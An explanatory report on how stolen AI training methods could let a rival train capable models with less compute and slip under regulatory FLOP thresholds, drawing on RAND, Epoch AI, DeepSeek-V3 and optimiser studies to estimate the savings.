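# Stolen AI training methods and the computing thresholds meant to flag frontier models

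## What is an algorithmic insight, and how can it replace computing power?

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system or makes it cheaper to build or run. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish some of their insights but keep others secret, because a better method lets a developer reach the same result with less computing. This matters to governments because several laws identify the most powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them, and proposals for international agreements on AI assume that inspectors could notice a large training run. A rival that stole the right methods might train a comparable model with a run small enough to escape notice.

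### Training runs and how their size is counted

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a structure called the architecture. A training run feeds the model a great deal of data and adjusts the weights step by step so that the model's outputs fit the data better. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can operate the model.

The adjusting is arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis of how regulators use this measure, distinguish the total from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. They give the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in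 a week. At that rate, a thousand such chips would take about a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model to pose systemic risk. In practice they would take longer, because chips never work at full speed throughout. Developers therefore link many thousands of chips into a cluster. In the field, "compute" means both the work done and the capacity to do it.

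Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs roughly $7 million, based on an hourly price that they call rather optimistic. The figure covers only the final run, not salaries or exploratory compute, which a developer uses for experiments, failed runs and tests before settling on a design.

Training has two stages. Pretraining, the large first stage, uses general data such as text from the internet. Post-training then shapes what the model can do, through methods such as fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen datasets, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, while post-training methods could improve a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. The proportions were soon changing. Dario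 Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to scale up spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars (*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay on a Chinese rival's cheap and capable models).

### What counts as an insight

The fullest definition comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, count as an insight any new technique, method or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems substantially better, for example more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. They sort them into three categories:

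- **Training-time insights** improve a model before or during its main training. Examples are the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models; better optimisers, the rules for adjusting weights at each step; and findings about how to divide a compute budget between the size of the model and the amount of data.
- **Post-training insights** add ability to a model that already exists, typically at low cost. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training.
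- **Inference insights** concern the use of the finished model. Some make it faster or cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. Others draw better answers out of it, for instance by having it reason in steps.

The categories of training and deployment insights overlap. RAND's examples place distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, under training in one place and under deployment in another. An insight used only after training can still matter for a compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which a legal or treaty duty applies. A method that gets better answers from a finished model adds nothing to the training total, but it can bring a small model's results closer to those of a larger one.

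RAND's definition excludes weights, chips and general knowledge that is already public, but it includes a private implementation of a public idea. It also includes data strategies, such as a new way of cleaning or selecting text at scale, but not raw datasets. A developer's data pipeline, meaning the methods and code that collect, filter, mix and synthesise its training data, is therefore an insight.

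That distinction may matter a good deal. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that much of algorithmic progress (the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability) probably comes from better data. If so, some of the most valuable know-how lies in data pipelines. But part of the gain would come from the datasets themselves, which developers spend billions of dollars to acquire and which are much bulkier to steal than a description of a method.

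### The compute multiplier

Engineers express the worth of a training technique as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed capability:

compute needed = original compute ÷ multiplier

Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train by the old method, and someone finds a technique with a multiplier of 5. The same model now takes one fifth as much, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer could instead keep the budget at 10²⁵ FLOP and train a better model that would have needed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the old method. This 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is the run's effective compute, which is the actual compute times the multiplier. Effective compute allows runs that use different methods to be compared on one scale.

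In his essay, Amodei wrote that developers often find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. Ten independent multipliers of 1.2 would together cut the computing needed about sixfold, although real techniques overlap, so the combined gain is usually smaller. Such combined gains are one reason a whole training recipe, the full set of choices a developer makes in training a model, is worth more than any single technique in it.

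A multiplier has one advantage over the chips it replaces. In the machine-learning blog post *Compute Multipliers*, jbetker (2023) points out that chips in a larger cluster lose time communicating with one another, so 20% more chips might yield only 18% more work. A technique that is 20% more efficient avoids this loss.

The formula treats the multiplier as a fixed number, but often it is not. It depends on how performance is measured, and Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which test to use when they calculate effective compute, or at what point in a model's life to apply it. The multiplier can also depend on the size of the run. The Epoch AI essay cites experiments in which a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older architecture, the LSTM, in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Both runs are tiny compared with commercial ones, so these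 figures should not be extrapolated to that scale. But where a technique's advantage grows with scale, a thief who uses it in a deliberately small run will get less out of it than its inventor did in a large one.

### Stealing weights and stealing insights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run or fine-tune the model immediately, without doing any research of his own. He also has no large training run to hide, because the victim has already done the training. But he has only that model, which becomes outdated as newer ones come out.

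A thief who steals an algorithmic insight still has to train a model, which takes chips, data and engineers who can put the method into practice. But he can use the insight in every model he trains afterwards and adapt it to his own hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that this makes certain insights, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model. They give the example of RLHF. An adversary who had obtained its core techniques before publication could have made every language model he trained from then on much more usable.

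Stealing weights and stealing training methods overlap a little, since someone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Weights are useful to anyone with enough hardware to run them, including a criminal group, but a training recipe is worth little to a thief who can't carry it out, unless he can sell it to someone who can. A rival who could use stolen methods to train below a compute threshold must therefore already be a fairly capable developer, and would still need somewhere to do the smaller training run.

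### How an insight can fit into a conversation

RAND's analysts list four properties that decide how easily an insight leaks:

- **Size.** Some insights are a few lines of pseudocode. Others are bespoke training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines, which no one can carry out of the building in his head.
- **Access.** The more staff who need an insight for their daily work, the more people a spy can approach.
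- **Medium.** An insight may sit in source code, in a design document, on a slide for executives or only in a researcher's memory, and each calls for a different kind of theft. Often it sits in several of them at once.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from how a model behaves. A subtle training trick may leave no trace at all, in which case its owner would not recognise it in a rival's model either.

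How much a thief would want the insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before the field moves past it or someone else finds it independently, which may take weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how large or complicated it is. Their example is the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer, which lets a model weigh every part of its input against every other part. It is among the most consequential ideas in the field, and it is compact. Experts at a twenty-person workshop that RAND held in May 2025 thought an insight of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This was their judgement of what could happen, not a record of actual leaks.

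To find an algorithmic insight, a developer may test a great many ideas, most of which fail, and use a lot of computing power to learn which ones still work at scale. The result may fit in a single sentence specifying which setting to use, in what order, and with how much data. Someone who already trains large models needs only that sentence and can skip the search.

At a public event in March 2025, Amodei said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He gave no example, and he was asking for government help against industrial espionage at the time, so he had a reason to choose a high figure. The figure is still plausible. By the formula above, a multiplier of 1.2, which he counts as small, saves $100 million for a company that would otherwise spend $600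 million on training.

A few lines can describe a single multiplier, but a full training recipe also includes a large body of code and many decisions that its developers may never have written down. So a thief who wanted all of a rival's advantage would need far more than one conversation.

### Why regulators count compute

Lawmakers use training compute to single out the most powerful models. Ideally they would measure how dangerous each one is, but compute is more practical for three reasons.

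Compute can be calculated from hardware use. The EU's guidelines for general-purpose models include a formula that multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of AI models, gives the developers' own total on this basis, including the 32 chips used only to host the models that graded answers during reinforcement learning. Outsiders can also check such figures to some extent. Heim and Koessler observe that companies that rent out chips can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the architecture or the data.

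The amount of training compute is also known early, because a developer has to reserve its chips long before a big run starts. The drafters of the AI Act relied on this when they set the deadline for notifying the authorities, citing the "upfront allocation of compute resources" (quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page). Tests of what a model can do can't be run until the model exists, and a developer could make it do badly on them.

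The third reason is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, by which a model's performance improves as its training compute grows. *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act makes only the modest claim that training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by advisers to the state's government, is more cautious. It accepts the first two reasons but warns that any threshold may need frequent updates as methods improve, and it recommends compute at most as a cheap initial filter for deciding which developers to look at more closely.

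Stolen methods cast doubt on this third reason in particular. Heim and Koessler consider training compute hard to circumvent because, with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. They acknowledge that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, but describe this as natural, gradual progress that leaves regulators time to adjust the threshold. A thief's algorithms, however, can improve all at once through unpublished methods.

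## Which training techniques reduce which part of the computing bill?

A stolen method can shrink a training run in several ways, and different outsiders measure different aspects of a run. Legal thresholds are set in FLOP. A company that rents out chips bills by the chip-hour, meaning one chip working for one hour. An analyst with satellite images or electricity records can estimate how many chips a building holds, but not what they are calculating. A technique that halves one of these quantities may leave the others unchanged. Outsiders can't examine the methods that developers keep secret, but the published ones give a fair idea of the kinds of savings that exist, even if the best secret methods save more.

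One formula connects the quantities. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, use it to turn FLOP into money:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one chip × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches on average. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, a chip common in Chinese clusters, at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the 16-bit numbers that most training runs use. They assume that utilisation in pretraining is between 15% and 35%. At those rates, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes between 8 million and 19 million chip-hours, so one developer could pay more than twice as much as another for the same amount of computation.

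Dividing the chip-hours by the length of the run gives the size of the cluster. As jbetker points out, a developer can use an efficiency gain to train on fewer chips, finish the run faster or train a larger model, and only the first makes the cluster smaller.

How much outsiders know about each quantity varies by case. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from the size of the cluster and the length of the run, for which it had better evidence than for the number of FLOP. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based partly on satellite images, and the run at 90 to 165 days.

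### Fewer operations for the same result

Mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic on each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks of weights, the experts, and a small routing component that sends each token to only a few of them. The training bill then depends mainly on the active weights, those that a single token uses. The American AI company Essential AI (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, gives the standard approximation:

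training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion weights would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same data, 18 times as much. That ratio is not the compute multiplier, because a dense model of that size would presumably also perform better. Measuring the multiplier would require training a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same data until they performed equally well. The comparisons usually made at this scale are between different companies' models, so they mix the effect of the experts with everything else the companies did differently.

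The cluster also shrinks less than the FLOP count does, because all 671 billion weights must stay in the chips' memory whether or not a given token uses them, and the chips have to pass tokens to one another to reach the right experts.

Optimisers are easier to measure, because an engineer can swap one for another and leave the rest of the recipe alone. At each training step, the gradient gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error, and the optimiser calculates the actual change from the gradients. AdamW, the default for nearly a decade, sets the size of the change for each weight separately, using running averages of its past gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats a whole matrix of weights at once. It keeps a running average of the gradients, M, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength of each direction. Muon drops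 Σ and uses UVᵀ, which evens out the strength across directions. Otherwise, a few dominant directions would take up most of each change, and the model would learn slowly in the others.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, tested Muon at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Muon reached performance comparable to AdamW's with about 52% of the training FLOP, a multiplier of roughly 1.9. Muon had worked well on small models, but its advantage faded in larger runs because some weights grew too big. Two corrections restored the advantage. One shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and the other rescales Muon's changes to the size that AdamW's usually have. Both fit into a single line of the update rule. Moonshot published the corrections, but they are the kind of detail that decides whether a well-known technique works at scale.

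Other teams have since measured the gain. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) reports that Muon needs 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP. Essential AI found a much smaller saving, 10–15% fewer tokens, on models of up to 4 billion weights. These measurements put the multiplier between 1.1 and 2. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia compared optimisers on models of several billion weights and trillions of tokens, and Muon consistently did better than AdamW. Large developers have adopted it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions Moonshot's Kimi K2, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4. Muon is now public, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

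Reducing FLOP does not always reduce chip-hours by the same proportion, because Muon does extra work to even out a matrix at each update. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two very small language models and two image-recognition set-ups on a single chip, giving each optimiser the same number of tuning attempts. After the same amount of data, Muon had the lower error in all twenty paired comparisons. But its update step took 56–70% of the training time, against 6–9% for AdamW. After equal training time, Muon still did better on images by about 20%, while AdamW did better on language by 3–7%.

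They warn against carrying this result over to large models, with good reason. According to Essential AI, Muon's extra arithmetic matters less as the batch (the data the cluster processes in each step) grows, and large runs use very large batches. For a commercial run, the savings in FLOP and chip-hours are probably similar. But a thief who copied the method and wrote slow code for it could do less arithmetic than a rival and still keep his chips busy for just as long.

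The third way to save operations is to divide them better between model size and training data. By the formula above, a larger model means fewer training tokens for the same FLOP budget. In 2020, OpenAI advised favouring model size. The *Chinchilla* paper of 2022 showed that developers had been using far too little data. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per weight. For a dense model and a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, that means roughly 290 billion weights and 5.8 trillion tokens. A developer who already knows the formula only has to change two numbers to apply the finding.

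The *Chinchilla* rebalancing also turned out to be one of the largest gains on record. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter breaks down the improvement from the older LSTM architecture to a modern transformer, and nearly all of it comes from two changes, the switch to the transformer and the rebalancing. Both gains were larger in bigger runs. However, the breakdown extrapolates from very small experiments to runs of 10²³ FLOP, a step the essay itself calls heroic. If the pattern holds and secret methods resemble public ones, one or two discoveries would account for most of a leading developer's advantage, and a thief who missed them would get little from the rest.

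### Better data

Data methods are meant to teach the model more with each token. Filtering removes duplicates, spam and badly written text. Mixing sets the proportions of code, mathematics, ordinary prose and other text. Synthetic data is text that other models have written for training, often for particular tasks. All of these lower the number of tokens, and so the FLOP, that a model needs to reach a given level of performance.

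The saving from better data is much harder to estimate than the saving from an optimiser. The Epoch AI essay relies on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the move from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data, and to the money that developers spend on it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Such spending suggests that the data is valuable, but it doesn't show by what factor the data reduces the computing needed.

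The essay takes its figure from DistilBERT, an early case of distillation in which a small language model was trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a saving of more than thirtyfold. The comparison is reasonably controlled, since the two models are built alike. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made, and both models are tiny by present standards. The example also provides little evidence of what filtering or mixing achieves on its own.

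OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b about five years later with about the same compute, and the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both models are large, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of better data, because architecture, optimiser and post-training also changed over those five years. Developers can also choose data that resembles a well-known test, which raises the score by more than the model's general ability. The essay attributes most of the progress to better data but expresses uncertainty about whether the numbers add up, since some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

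Training on a lot of synthetic text reduces the computing in the final run, but part of that reduction is only moved earlier, because generating the text means running a model. Denain and Wu count that generation as part of the research before the final run. A thief who copies the data pipeline's code has to generate the text again, but one who copies the finished dataset, which is much larger, does not.

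### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Unlike the techniques above, post-training adds to the total compute. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model that has finished pretraining attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises or coding tasks. It writes out its working at length, usually many times for each problem. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. This saves compute only in comparison with reaching the same ability through pretraining alone, which would have taken far more.

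Developers publish few figures on post-training compute, so how much it adds is uncertain. For a cost estimate of OpenAI's o-series, the company's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed a range of 1% to 30% of the compute of the underlying model. The range is not a measurement, and its width fairly reflects how little outsiders know. It also describes models released up to early 2025, before the increase in spending on reinforcement learning that Amodei described was complete.

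The FLOP total understates how much hardware time this stage takes. Most of the work is generating the attempts, and chips run well below peak speed when they generate text. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1–10% in the appendix, against 15–35% for pretraining. At 25% utilisation, a stage of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million H800-hours. At 5%, it takes 5.6 million. A regulator who adds up FLOP would record the same total in both cases, despite the fivefold difference in chip time.

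Stolen post-training know-how would weaken a FLOP threshold the most. With an effective recipe, a developer could stop pretraining earlier, make up the lost ability through reinforcement learning, and use fewer FLOPs in total. The developer's chip-hours, however, might hardly fall or might even rise.

### The same operations on fewer chips

Other techniques leave the number of FLOP unchanged but reduce the chip-hours needed to perform them, by raising either the peak speed or the utilisation in the formula.

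Low-precision arithmetic raises a chip's peak speed. Training programs usually store numbers in 16 bits. With 8 bits, a chip can hold twice as many numbers in the same memory, move them faster and do more operations per second. Denain and Wu give the H800's peak as 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about one and a half times its 16-bit speed. If utilisation stays the same, chip-hours fall by about a third. Total FLOP does not change, because an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

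The drawback of short numbers is rounding error. They are accurate only within a limited range, and the weights in Liu and colleagues' early Muon runs grew beyond that range even with 16 bits. Engineers therefore use mixed precision, which keeps the sensitive parts of the calculation in longer numbers. Knowing which parts are sensitive, and how to keep a long run stable, is an insight in RAND's sense. Few developers report training in 8 bits. MiniMax-M2 was the only 8-bit run in Denain and Wu's sample of models from two Chinese companies.

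Better parallelism raises utilisation. No single chip can hold a large model, so engineers divide the work. They can give each group of chips different data, layers of the model, slices of a matrix or experts. Chips then spend much of their time waiting for results from other chips. A developer who raised utilisation from 15% to 35%, the two ends of Denain and Wu's range, would cut chip-hours by more than half while performing the same number of operations. Individual techniques bring much smaller gains. Akhtar and colleagues cite a test on a model with 8 billion weights in which MuonBP, a variant of Muon that reduces traffic between chips, processed 8% more data per hour than ordinary Muon.

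Saving memory can also matter, because a cluster needs enough chips to hold the model it trains. Muon keeps one running average for each weight it handles, while AdamW keeps two, which halves the optimiser's additional memory according to Liu and colleagues. But peak memory fell by only 0.6–2.4% in the small models that Akhtar and colleagues trained, so the halving may save little in practice.

Techniques that raise chip utilisation reduce the number of chips and the electricity a training run needs, but not its FLOP count, so they can't bring it below a compute threshold. They do affect outside estimates of FLOP. A million H800-hours come to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at 15% utilisation and 1.2 × 10²⁴ at 35%. An inspector who knew the exact chip-hours but assumed ordinary engineering, at 15%, would estimate less than half the true figure for a developer whose excellent engineering reached 35%.

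### Experiments that a thief can skip

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

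The $5 billion rests on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was still a projection. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the latter spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years and counted $2 billion. Denain and Wu later found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange:

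| Developer | Compute spending on R&D | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between jobs and after failures.

A thief who obtained a complete and tested recipe could in principle skip the experiments and pay only for the final run. That would cut his research bill to about a tenth, based on OpenAI's figures. He would probably save less, because some of the other 90% went into products he doesn't want and ideas for future models, and he would still need experiments to fit the recipe to his hardware.

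Followers that don't steal methods also skip experiments, because they learn from publications, from rumours and from knowing that something has worked for someone else. If this saved them much compute, companies behind the frontier would put a larger share of their compute into final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that prediction, though its share drops to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai hardly fits it. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

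A thief who steals good hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that engineers fix before training, avoids having to search for them. Essential AI trained a model of 3.7 billion weights for 100 hours on 128 chips. Testing every combination of eight values for each of two hyperparameters would have taken 64 such runs and nearly 820,000 chip-hours, close to 30% of what DeepSeek used for the final run of a model with 671 billion weights. Nobody needs to do this, because engineers can use published methods to tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. A thief therefore saves only the computing needed for that more efficient search.

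New techniques tend to need more searching for good settings than old ones. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimiser and worked out how far a developer would fall short of the best one if he tried only a few. With a single random attempt, the average shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for the older AdamW. After five attempts it was 1.7% and 0.4%. A method's settings are therefore part of its value, because someone who learns only its name has to run the search himself.

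These techniques reduce the computing that the whole company needs from month to month, which chip sales and data-centre construction reflect, but not the FLOP of the final run. Company-wide computing is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That sum includes serving users, so it isn't directly comparable with the $5 billion. But if experiments still take most of the research share, a rival without access to their results has far more to catch up on than in 2024.

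### DeepSeek-V3, item by item

DeepSeek-V3 combines most of these savings, and its developer published enough to check them. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips in 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take 57 days if the whole cluster was busy throughout. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost $5.6 million, the figure the model became known for.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to estimate DeepSeek's training run at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculated from the active weights. Either figure is about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The same formulas predict 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close enough to the published number that the paper concludes DeepSeek's design is still subject to the known scaling laws.

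That agreement is useful because some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes. A further check shows that DeepSeek's account of the final run is at least internally consistent. H800s running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic could perform at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.788 million GPU-hours. A run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore implies a utilisation of 33%, which is high but within the range that Denain and Wu consider normal. DeepSeek also used mixed precision, which would lower that figure somewhat.

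DeepSeek-V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta had released five months earlier. Meta used 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, eleven times as many as DeepSeek, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates Llama as comparable to DeepSeek-V3 or worse. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the approximation above, Llama took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also eleven times as many. The difference in FLOP therefore accounts for almost all of the difference in chip-hours, and it exists because DeepSeek-V3 runs each token through 37 billion weights instead of the 405 billion that Llama uses.

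DeepSeek and Meta got almost the same amount of arithmetic out of each chip-hour, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, although DeepSeek used the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's own hardware paper, attributes the low cost to designing software and hardware together. Judging by these numbers, that work mostly made up for a worse chip, and the saving over Llama came from the mixture-of-experts design.

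DeepSeek's data and post-training also differed from Meta's, and either could partly explain how its model performed as well as Meta's with so much less training compute. One therefore can't conclude that mixture-of-experts has a multiplier of eleven.

DeepSeek could practically train on a smaller cluster because its run needed fewer total chip-hours. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, said a model this capable was supposed to need a cluster of closer to 16,000 chips. A run using as many chip-hours as Llama's would have taken more than 600 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips.

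DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million covers the official training run but not the earlier research or the ablation experiments, in which engineers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. The chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis think that figure is probably only a small part of the full bill, according to the German news site heise online (*DeepSeek*). If DeepSeek divided its spending as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, the compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is a guess by analogy, and it excludes salaries and hardware purchases.

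The famous cost figure for DeepSeek V3 is useful for the question of theft. It is a fairly good measure of what V3 would cost someone who already had the finished recipe and the data, though a poor measure of what it cost DeepSeek. That person would also need staff who could carry out the recipe. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an analysis in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, estimates that only three to five other laboratories had done the many optimisations in DeepSeek's software well.

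The table below shows how each technique affects the quantities that outsiders might measure. The cluster size column assumes that the final run lasts as long with the technique as without it.

| Technique | FLOP of the final run | Chip-hours of the final run | Cluster size | Exploratory compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Much lower for a given number of weights; multiplier unclear | Lower, less the cost of extra communication | Lower, but all weights must fit in memory | Little changed |
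| Muon in place of AdamW | 10–50% lower | Probably lower in large runs; no gain in tests on very small language models | Follows chip-hours | Higher until the developer finds good settings |
| Better balance of model size and data | Lower, and more so in larger runs | Lower | Lower | Little changed once the rule is known |
| Better data | Lower; multiplier unclear | Lower | Lower | Higher if the developer generates synthetic data |
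| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Perhaps 1–30% higher, in place of much more pretraining | Higher by more than the FLOP suggest | Depends on how much pretraining it replaces | Higher while the developer works out the recipe |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Unchanged | Up to a third lower | Up to a third lower | Fewer chip-hours for the same experiments |
| Better parallelism | Unchanged | Lower, by more than half at the extreme | Lower | Fewer chip-hours for the same experiments |
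| Another developer's experimental results | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower, at most by the 90% of R&D compute spending seen at OpenAI |

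## How much computing would a stolen lead save?

Outsiders don't know all the techniques a leading developer keeps secret, so they can't add up a thief's savings item by item. They can estimate the total from the yearly rate of algorithmic progress and the number of months by which followers trail the leader. If the leader's methods are ahead by as much as methods improve in those months, these two numbers give the compute multiplier a thief could hope for. The lag is fairly well known, but published estimates of the rate run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

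### How fast the compute requirement falls

The standard estimate has long been that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance about 3-fold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues reached this figure in 2024 by comparing hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size and amount of training data and assuming that methods improved at a steady pace. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this pace adds up to a 22,000-fold gain over the period. Official summaries still rely on research from 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year from a study published that year.

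The 2024 estimate assumes that every developer had equally good methods at any given date, as one of its co-authors concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter. If that were true, stealing another developer's methods would save no computing. Developers with the best methods also tend to train the largest models, so gains from more computing can be mistaken for gains from better methods, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

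Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate methods from chips. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On this scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

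Here k is the rate at which more compute raises capability when the methods stay the same, and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of models from Meta, called LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Meta trained the models of each family by one recipe at different sizes, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could work out b for every leading model whose training compute they knew, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later can therefore divide the FLOP by

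e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. Estimating k from the LLaMA family alone gives a yearly factor of 5, while LLaMA 2 alone gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20. LLaMA 3.1 has the lowest k, so the formula attributes less of the progress to extra compute and more to methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their range across all three families is 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was 9.

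*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also compares models of the same family, but measures them by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Its estimate is about 3.5 times a year, close to the 2024 figure.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, got much higher numbers without a formula for capability. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index of test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. For each level of the index, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute against release date.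 The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

Scher weighted each of the dozen slopes by how much he trusted the data at that level. The weighted mean was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57 times, which he rounded to 60. The median was only 16 times, because a few very steep slopes pull up the mean, including one that implies a 30,000-fold improvement a year. His own forecast, which also took other research into account, was about 20 times for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

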